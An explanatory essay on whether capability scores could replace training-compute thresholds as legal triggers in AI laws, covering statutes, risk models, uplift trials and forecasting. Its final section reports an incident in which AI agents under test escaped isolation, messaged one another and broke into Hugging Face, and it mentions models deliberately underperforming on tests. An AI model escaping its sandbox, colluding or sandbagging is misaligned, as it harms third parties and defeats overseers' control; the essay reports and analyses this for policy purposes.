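# What a capability metric needs before it can serve as a legal trigger for AI regulation

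## What a legal trigger does, and why AI laws use training compute

A legal trigger is a fact that, once established, places a person, company or product under a legal duty. Many fields of law use them. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks of its service, while a smaller platform need not. Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models at a given time, also need a trigger because they place duties on only a few developers. Most of these laws use training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), and a trigger set at a number of these operations is called a compute threshold.

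The main alternative to training compute is a capability metric, a score or grade for what a model can do, based on testing. It seems the more natural choice because lawmakers worry about what models can do, not the amount of computation used to train them. Whether it would work depends in part on the trigger's purpose.

### Three jobs for a trigger

A trigger can select models for scrutiny, requiring their developers to notify an authority, run tests and report the results. It can require specific safeguards, such as stronger protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model). Or it can block release until the developer meets some condition.

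These jobs tolerate different amounts of error. Suppose a duty costs *C* when it falls on a harmless model and averts harm worth *H* when it falls on a dangerous one. If the model is dangerous with probability *p*, the duty is worth imposing when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). If the duty costs a hundredth of the harm it averts, a 1% chance of danger is enough. If cost and harm are equal, the chance has to exceed 50%. The calculation is crude, since a report averts harm only through what the regulator does with it, but it shows why a metric good enough to justify requiring a notification may be far from good enough to justify keeping a product off the market.

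Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reach the same ordering without algebra. They argue that lawmakers should attach light, provisional duties to crude proxies for risk and keep burdensome, definitive duties for better ones. They draw on environmental regulation, where US officials first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

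A trigger that selects models for scrutiny should err towards catching too many. A false alarm creates some paperwork, but a dangerous model that falls below the threshold escapes every later check that depends on selection. A trigger that blocks release must produce far fewer false alarms, because each one keeps a harmless product from its users and gives its developer a reason to sue.

### The case for compute

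Training compute serves as a proxy for capability, which in turn serves as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler add a link between compute and capability: loss, which measures how badly a model predicts data. More training compute goes with lower loss, a relation researchers have fitted with curves known as scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks. More capable models pose more risk because people can misuse them for more dangerous ends and rely on them more heavily.

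The links from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk are all loose. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least over part of the size range. Loss can fall smoothly while a particular skill appears to improve suddenly. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to do harm, whether the technology favours attackers or defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack. The correlation with compute weakens at each link. To use invented figures, if each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute and risk, the two would correlate at only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Even Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". A capability metric would remove the need for the first two links, but it would still depend on the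 link from capability to risk.

Training compute is convenient in a way lawyers value, because anyone with the records can count it. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take about ten thousand of them a year. Heim and Koessler concede that no standard counting method exists. They think this matters little while the compute behind the largest runs grows about fourfold a year, since a modest counting error then amounts to only a few months of progress.

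Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, from the design of the model and the amount of data. A law can therefore require protection against theft during training, whereas a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. Outsiders can check the compute figure, because a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. With training methods held fixed, a developer who uses fewer operations to stay under a compute threshold gets a weaker model, but a developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without making it much less capable.

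Compute thresholds have another advantage, which has little to do with danger. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million, and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. They count only the final large run and use a rental price they acknowledge is optimistic.

They therefore conclude that compute should serve as an "initial filter", after which capability tests help to decide which safeguards a model needs. They rule out using capability evaluations as the filter, "at least currently", because the tests are hard to carry out and come late. California's legislature has since written similar priorities into law. Under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the state's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier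 model every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it, according to the archived statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Compute meets all three criteria well, almost by definition. Anyone who proposed a capability metric to the department would have to show that it met them nearly as well.

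### The figures in law

The EU AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It treats training compute as evidence of these capabilities and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The developer may then try to show that its model poses no systemic risk.

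In the United States the usual threshold is ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set it at 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, 2025), but California's SB 53 uses the same 10^26 figure. That law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

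New York also uses the figure of 10^26 operations. The original version of its law covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, along with models that developers derived from these by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation clause. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Removing the distillation clause narrowed the definition, while removing the cost test widened it, because at Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million, a model just over the compute threshold would have failed that test. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the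 enrolled text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, both contain the figure of 10^26. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Instrument | Compute threshold | Main duties above the line | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
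| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological models) | Notify the government; report security measures and results of adversarial testing | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report; report critical safety incidents; larger companies also publish a risk framework | In force |
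| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | As in California; larger companies also file a disclosure statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | As in California; larger companies also commission a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

In the three state laws, "larger companies" are those that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each company's risk framework must describe the capability thresholds it sets for itself and the safeguards that follow from them. The statutes thus use compute to select companies for scrutiny and largely let each company decide when specific safeguards take effect.

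New York's law comes closest to blocking release. A large developer may not develop or deploy a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and doesn't depend on whether the model is dangerous.

### Why compute fits less well over time

As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability. If a legislature sets its threshold at 10^26 operations because models above it look worrying, equally capable models will fall below it some years later and escape regulation. Heim and Koessler see this as gradual drift and a reason to lower thresholds from time to time. Falling prices, however, are a reason to raise them, and a single threshold cannot move in both directions. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys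 on AI chips doubled about every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller firms.

A second difficulty is that "training" no longer has a clear boundary. In 2024 developers put most of their computing into pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Fine-tuning, the later adjustment of the model, usually took about 1% as much. Heim and Koessler therefore advised regulators to count only pre-training, though they acknowledged that later improvements could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On that estimate, a model just under the EU threshold could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations.

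A year later, Heim's advice had changed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study he co-wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters. It reports that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because of synthetic data, which other AI systems generate, and self-play, in which a system learns from its own attempts. Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Much of the computation goes into making the attempts, and it can be hard to say whether this is training a model or running one. The three state laws count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards their 10^26 threshold, which closes the most obvious gap, but a regulator still has to decide which operations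 are part of each. The study could offer only limited help with this, because the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only developer of the new reasoning models that had published details of its training.

Training compute also leaves out the computing that a model uses once it is finished. Many models give better answers when they reason for longer or make several attempts and choose the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that neither the EU threshold nor the American order took any account of this. The state laws don't either, because they count only the original training run and later modifications. Ansari suggests that a capability which would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference while running. He gives no measurement for this, so the factor of a hundred deserves caution, though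 the direction seems right. This also complicates capability metrics, because a model that does better with more computing while running has no single level of capability for a statute to cite.

Finally, a fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two exceeded 10^26. To forecast later counts, they projected total spending on AI computing, divided it among training runs of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and counted the models above each threshold. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). The number of regulated models may differ, because some models will never reach the market in question and the database behind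 the forecast leaves out obscure ones. Even so, an agency with enough staff to oversee two models could have about 80 to oversee by the end of 2028.

Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It captures a steady 14 to 16 models a year at the median. Erben and colleagues recommend something similar, using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to mark a fixed level of capability. This keeps the regulator's workload stable, but a moving threshold only ranks models against each other and doesn't show whether any of them is dangerous. It may be enough for selecting models to scrutinize, but it gives a regulator no basis for requiring a particular safeguard, let alone blocking a release.

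Supporters and critics of compute disagree less than their tone suggests, and none of them would let compute alone decide which safeguards a model finally needs. Pistillo and colleagues want the threshold to be a filter that leads to further scrutiny. Ansari thinks training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, but would still keep it as a pre-screen. The supporters are not fully independent of one another, since Heim is an author of all three works that defend compute here.

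### From counting operations to testing models

The simplest capability test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare different models' results. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests a skill that could cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. It may be a benchmark, or it may rest on the judgement of experts who watch the model work.

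The result of a capability test depends on the testing setup as well as the model. Testers run the model with software called a harness, which gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. They also differ in how much effort they put into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training to bring out the best a model can do. A model that fails a hacking task when asked once with a simple prompt may pass it with a code editor and fifty attempts. Heim and Koessler want evaluators to elicit as much of a model's full capability as they can, because people will use the enhanced model rather than the bare one. That is sensible advice for finding danger, but it makes the score depend on the model, the harness and the tester, whereas an operation count describes only the training run.

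A capability metric would therefore need several properties before a statute could rely on it. The score must be linked to harm, not just to skill at tests, and it must be available before the duty applies. The law must set a standard for how testers elicit a model's capabilities, or the same model could pass in one laboratory and fail in another. Even then, competent testers must get the same result, or differ by a margin the law can allow for. The metric must resist manipulation, whether a developer arranges a low score or the model deliberately underperforms. It must also be stable enough that a threshold keeps its meaning as models improve. Developers must be able to know what the standard is, which is difficult when publishing a test would make it useless or teach attackers. They must also be able to contest results they believe are wrong.

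## Linking a capability score to expected harm

Suppose a statute imposed a duty on any company whose model solved at least 60% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark. A company whose model scored 61% would ask what difference between 59% and 61% justifies the expense of complying. Legislators would face that question while drafting the bill, and a court might later put it to the regulator. A good answer would have to connect the score to the harm that models with that score are likely to cause.

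A capability threshold is a level of ability above which a developer must take extra safety measures. A risk threshold is a limit on the harm itself, stated as a likelihood and a severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that AI must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A test can show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but regulators need a risk threshold to explain why the capability threshold is set at that level.

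Older industries have such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

These numbers have a weaker basis than they appear to. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied figures already in use elsewhere. Still, a citizen can compare a 1 in a million risk with the risk of driving and object if it seems too high, which isn't possible with a score of 60% on a benchmark.

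A risk threshold needs a figure for how severe the harm must be and another for how likely it must be, and California and New York law sets only the first. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that both states define a catastrophic risk as one of materially contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

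Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds with a risk model, which maps the routes from an AI model's abilities to harm. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable, then uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which risk would exceed that amount. That level becomes the capability threshold that developers test against. The proposal would also correct how AI companies assessed risk in 2024, when they mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely this was.

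Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, are less confident that the calculation will produce a threshold at all. For rare or unprecedented catastrophes, they expect risk estimates to span a very broad range of plausible values. They advise setting thresholds with a margin of safety and accepting "good, not perfect" ones. They also count discrimination and unwelcome changes in social norms among intolerable risks, which makes it harder to find a common unit of harm. A statute limited to deaths and economic damage avoids that difficulty but leaves out the other harms.

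### From a threat scenario to a figure for harm

A quantitative risk model starts with a threat scenario, for instance a criminal group that encrypts a small company's files and demands a ransom. The modeller estimates how many groups attempt this, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Multiplying the four gives expected harm per year:

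expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

The modeller estimates expected harm twice, first assuming that attackers have no useful AI and then assuming that they have the model being assessed. The difference between the two estimates is the expected harm that the model adds.

The law would have to specify the baseline against which a model's added harm is measured. If a company may count its competitors' models as part of the existing world, its own model will seem to add little harm, and every competitor can make the same argument. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could then behave recklessly partly because they expect others to.

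Expected harm also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. The factor is lower when the developer vets its customers, and can be higher when the developer publishes the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards. Two models with identical test scores may therefore warrant different treatment.

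The most detailed published attempt at such a model is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It covers nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers took baseline figures from incident data and case studies, and a specialist reviewed each scenario. The model splits each attack into steps, such as gaining entry or moving through the network. An attacker must succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the one before.

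They then tied these quantities to scores on two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For a given benchmark task, each expert assumed that attackers had an AI able to solve it, then estimated how many groups would attack or how likely a step would be to succeed. Each answer included a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a degree of confidence in that range. One scenario required 50 such answers from each expert. The experts discussed their reasons and answered again. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew values from the stated ranges and multiplied them, producing a spread of possible yearly losses.

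This takes a lot of experts' time. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts, and a human specialist checked for implausible values.

The ransomware scenario is the only one of the nine with estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Their estimates of the increase in total risk were also much lower, in places less than a tenth of the human estimates. The other eight scenarios rely on simulated experts, with no human estimates for comparison.

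With that caveat, Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, and that an AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks would raise them further. The estimated risk fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline data supported, which lowered the averages, so that part of the result is probably an artefact.

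Phishing showed the largest increase from the AI of the time, but it depends on deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests. The score is used here as a proxy for general progress in AI, so a statute that based its threshold on this scenario would regulate models for an ability the test doesn't measure.

The human experts also disagreed about how much they knew. The correlation between how far their estimates were from the group's and how wide their ranges were averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08, though one would expect outliers to give wider ranges. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that other experts can see precisely where they disagree.

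Anterola and colleagues tried to extend the same approach to a common threshold for the whole industry. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate, so a threshold based only on reported losses would greatly understate the harm. They chose illustrative values for the model's other inputs, including success rates and exposure factors. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

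The lack of agreed methods is already a legal problem. The Code of Practice under the EU AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, report no consensus on what the state of the art is. They trace part of the trouble to methods borrowed from nuclear engineering, which assume that engineers can list the ways a system may fail. A general-purpose AI can fail, or help someone do harm, in ways that nobody has listed. (Murray, Raman and several of their collaborators are among the authors, so this is partly the field's verdict on its own work.)

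### What a laboratory trial measured

Measuring uplift, meaning how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, would reduce the need to rely on experts' guesses about it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured it in a physical laboratory with the largest randomized trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

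The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the comparison is weak evidence about whether the models helped. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

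Other results suggested that language models helped modestly. In growing cells, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them. The team then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated a 1.42-fold uplift on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true uplift was above 1.

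Tests on a computer are more alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with language models raised their accuracy on biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. The contrast matters for a statute because benchmarks are much cheaper to run than laboratory trials. In the laboratory trial, language models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

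The trial's results apply to the AI of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating them as an estimate of the worst that frontier models can do. Newer models may help more, and novices may get better at using them.

### A worked example

An invented example shows what it would take to turn the trial's estimate into a legal threshold. In this example, people attempt a certain kind of attack 100 times a year and 0.1% of attempts succeed without AI, which gives 0.1 successes a year, or one a decade. If AI made the whole attack 1.42 times as likely to succeed, it would add about 0.04 successes a year. At the ends of the interval, the change would range from a reduction of 0.026 to an increase of 0.162 successes a year.

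If each success does $1 billion of damage, the figure in the state laws, the central estimate of added harm is $42 million a year, within a range from minus $26 million to $162 million. If the legislature will tolerate up to $100 million a year in added harm, the model is below that limit at the central estimate and above it at the top of the range.

The line itself also moves. Uplift reaches the legislature's limit *L* when it equals 1 + *L*/*B*, where *B* is the yearly harm without AI. Keeping everything else fixed and changing only the number of attempts gives very different capability thresholds:

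| Attempts a year | Harm without AI | Uplift at which AI adds $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 million | 11-fold |
| 100 | $100 million | 2-fold |
| 1,000 | $1 billion | 1.1-fold |

A model with 1.42-fold uplift exceeds the threshold in the bottom row but falls below it in the other two. No capability test can show which row is right. As Koessler and colleagues observe, companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on how many people want to cause harm and how able they are. A developer therefore can't work out the proper threshold alone. The regulator has to set it, and may not be able to publish all its reasons.

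### Why uplift on one task need not carry over to an attack

The example uses 1.42 as the uplift on a complete attack, but Hong and colleagues estimated it for a typical laboratory task. An attack requires a series of successes, and the effect on the series depends on which steps the AI helps with. If the AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42 at only one step, it multiplies the chance of overall success by 1.42 too. The same help at each of five steps multiplies the overall chance by 5.8, provided that no step's probability reaches 100%. If one of the five steps remains impossible, help with the other four doesn't change the overall chance.

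Uncertainty also compounds. If the true factor were the same at all five steps, the trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62 would become roughly 0.2 to 120 for the whole sequence. This overstates the real uncertainty, since five separate estimates would not all be wrong in the same direction, but it shows how little we can infer about a long chain from a wide interval on one task.

The trial also left out parts of a real project. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately rather than as one process. The trial did not cover making or releasing a weapon. The measured uplift could overestimate the uplift for a whole attack if AI is of little use in obtaining materials or handling a pathogen. It could also be an underestimate, because a determined group may have years, several members and some training.

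The estimated effect also depends on the method of analysis. For the three core tasks, the raw completion rates give a ratio of 0.79, which suggests that language models made success slightly less likely. The statistical model, which also uses data from the other tasks, gives 1.32 for the same sequence. Both intervals include 1, so the estimates don't contradict each other. But if a statute relied on "measured uplift" without specifying the method, companies and regulators could choose the analysis that gave the result they preferred.

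### The thresholds companies use

Faced with these difficulties, AI companies have mostly described their thresholds in words. Anterola and colleagues set the cyber thresholds of three companies side by side in July 2026:

| Company and level | What puts a model over the line | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It automates complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Ability |
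| OpenAI, Critical | Given tools, it builds working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Ability |
| Google DeepMind | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | None |

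Anthropic's earlier policy listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold undecided. The company dropped the category in February 2026 but still tests for cyberattack capability.

Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger, so they think a common minimum is feasible at that level. But a model could reach High without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold, because an ability adds little expected harm if few attackers can access it. No other company in the comparison has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level.

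OpenAI's wording is easier to test against. An evaluator can run a model on a practice network and see whether it completes an attack, although "reasonably hardened" doesn't specify how strong the targets' defences must be. The Critical threshold is higher, because "many" real systems have to be vulnerable and the model has to work without human help. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what a legislature cares about, but applying it requires the kind of risk model whose builders don't yet trust its numbers.

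Verbal thresholds also leave room for precaution. Under a voluntary framework, a company that cannot show that its model falls short of a level may apply that level's safeguards anyway. A statute would have to specify whether such doubt is enough to require an unwilling company to apply them. Otherwise a developer could stay below the threshold by gathering less evidence.

Some dangers may not fit an expected-harm threshold. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose looking for a break in the trend of AI progress, because the danger has no single route to harm that a modeller could quantify.

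### Whether the uncertainty rules out a legal number

One objection to a harm-based threshold is that nobody can estimate the harm well enough. There are few past incidents to draw on, experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers vary widely, and the people making the estimates may have an interest in the answer. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the figures or have different assessors judge each step of an attack, so that no assessor controls the overall estimate.

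Defenders of a capability metric can reply that compute thresholds are no better grounded. The EU and American state thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and neither the AI Act nor the state laws include an estimate of the harm that a model just above the threshold would cause. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the governor's request. If a statute can use a round number of operations without a harm estimate, it seems unfair to demand a precise forecast of deaths and damage from a capability score.

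This reply works for choosing a threshold, but it doesn't help with deciding which side of it a model is on. A developer can count operations and know fairly well whether it has passed 10^26, even if that threshold is arbitrary. A threshold of 2-fold uplift would be less arbitrary, but even after eight weeks of laboratory work with 153 people, the trial's interval extends well above and well below 2.

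How much this matters depends on what the threshold triggers. If the logarithm of uplift follows a bell curve fitted to the trial's interval, the chance that uplift on a typical task exceeds 2-fold is about 13%. If, again for illustration, this were the chance that a model was dangerous, a duty would be worth imposing under the previous section's rule if it cost less than about 15% of the harm it averted. Reporting and further testing could easily meet that condition, but a ban on release might not.

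Any threshold based on such evidence would need regular revision, because the trial's participants used AI that is now more than a year old. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to allow for changes to the metric as well as to the threshold value. For a capability threshold, a regulator could then replace a benchmark once laboratory results showed that its scores no longer tracked what people could do with the model.

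## Whether the measurement exists before the duty must apply

A score fails as a trigger if it arrives after the duty should have begun, even if it has a sound link to harm. A metric is available for a given duty if the developer can get a result, and act on it, before that duty should take effect.

| Point in the model's life | A duty that could begin there | What the developer can measure by then |
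|---|---|---|
| Before training | Notify an authority; secure the computers | Planned compute and data; scores of smaller models |
| During training | Protect the weights; monitor the model's actions | Operations so far; scores of checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) |
| Before use inside the company | Limit who may use the model, and for what | Scores of the trained model |
| Before release | Add safeguards; publish test results | The same scores, plus results from outside testers |
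| After a later change | Test again; update the safeguards | Scores of the changed model |

Compute is available in every row, at least as an estimate, but the model's own scores are not. California's legislators tried to avoid this problem by using expected scores instead. In May 2024, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law and AI, the state's Senate passed a version of SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed. It covered any model with enough training compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to match, on common benchmarks, a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could apply that test before training began, but only if it could predict benchmark scores.

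### Forecasting a capability before training ends

The usual way to forecast a score is to train a series of small models, plot their scores against compute, and extend the curve. This works badly on hard tests because small models score close to zero, so there is no trend to extend. In one case, a standard forecast based on two small models was that a larger model would score near 100% on a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%.

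van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get a signal from weak models. They showed each model part of a worked solution, varied how much it saw, and fitted one curve to both the size of the model and the size of the hint. Setting the hint to zero then gave the forecast for a larger model on the original test. Across school mathematics, competition mathematics and a difficult expert exam, the median error fell from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

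Suppose a law sets a threshold of 60% on some benchmark, and a developer forecasts 55% for its next model. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a median size of 4.3 points, the model has about a 22% chance of reaching the threshold. With a median error of 21 points, the chance is about 44%, and the regulator learns very little from the forecast. A 22% chance could justify protecting the weights during training, if the burden of doing so is small compared with the harm.

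None of these tests measured a dangerous capability, though. The method needs a worked solution to every problem, and for a test of weapons-related biology those solutions would be hazardous. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest using the first part of a successful attack as the hint in a hacking test, but they did not try it. The largest model in their only purpose-built series used 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold in the American state laws. In that series, the mean error of a variant of the method was 3.3 points when the team averaged several training runs at most model sizes, and 10.2 points when they used only one run at each size.

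Researchers disagree about how reliable such forecasts are in general. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task scores closely followed a simple scaling trend only 39% of the time, and that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could alter the trend completely. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports accurate predictions of task scores directly from the training budget, based on 130 experiments and twelve benchmarks.

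Part of the gap may come from how much each developer or researcher holds constant. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar capabilities as long as the mix of training data stays fixed. Competition gives developers good reason to change their data between the small models and the large one, and a developer that does so can no longer rely on this result. A regulator would also struggle to check the forecast from outside. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) had to use release dates instead of compute because most frontier developers no longer publish how much compute they use.

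Once training has begun, the developer can test checkpoints. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its earlier results. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional curve. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested nine checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model on repairing real software, and found that the ranking of models held after they all received the same light fine-tuning.

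Fine-tuning of commercial models is seldom light, and it differs between companies. *No Second Run* (2026) found that checkpoint scores do not fully capture how much a model will gain from later training, and that the same checkpoint can score differently under different test procedures. Its remedy is to try several procedures and keep the best score, but even that score is closer to a minimum than to a forecast of the finished model's capability. If a checkpoint passes a threshold for dangerous capability, that is good evidence that the duty should begin, but falling short is only weak evidence that the finished model will too. A statute could therefore sensibly use checkpoint tests to start a duty but not to end one.

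### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which act on their own through software tools, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It had disabled some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' true abilities. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got around the controls and reached the internet on 8 July. While trying to pass the test, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day.

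METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a partly independent account. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine. OpenAI is the only source for earlier events in training, which were outside their remit.

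The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A trigger that applied at release would have been too late for Hugging Face, and might never have applied to this model. A trigger that waited for the test result would also have been too late, because the harm happened during the test. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or while the company uses it internally. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that current law has this gap too, because the EU AI Act generally leaves out internal research models and testing before a product reaches the market.

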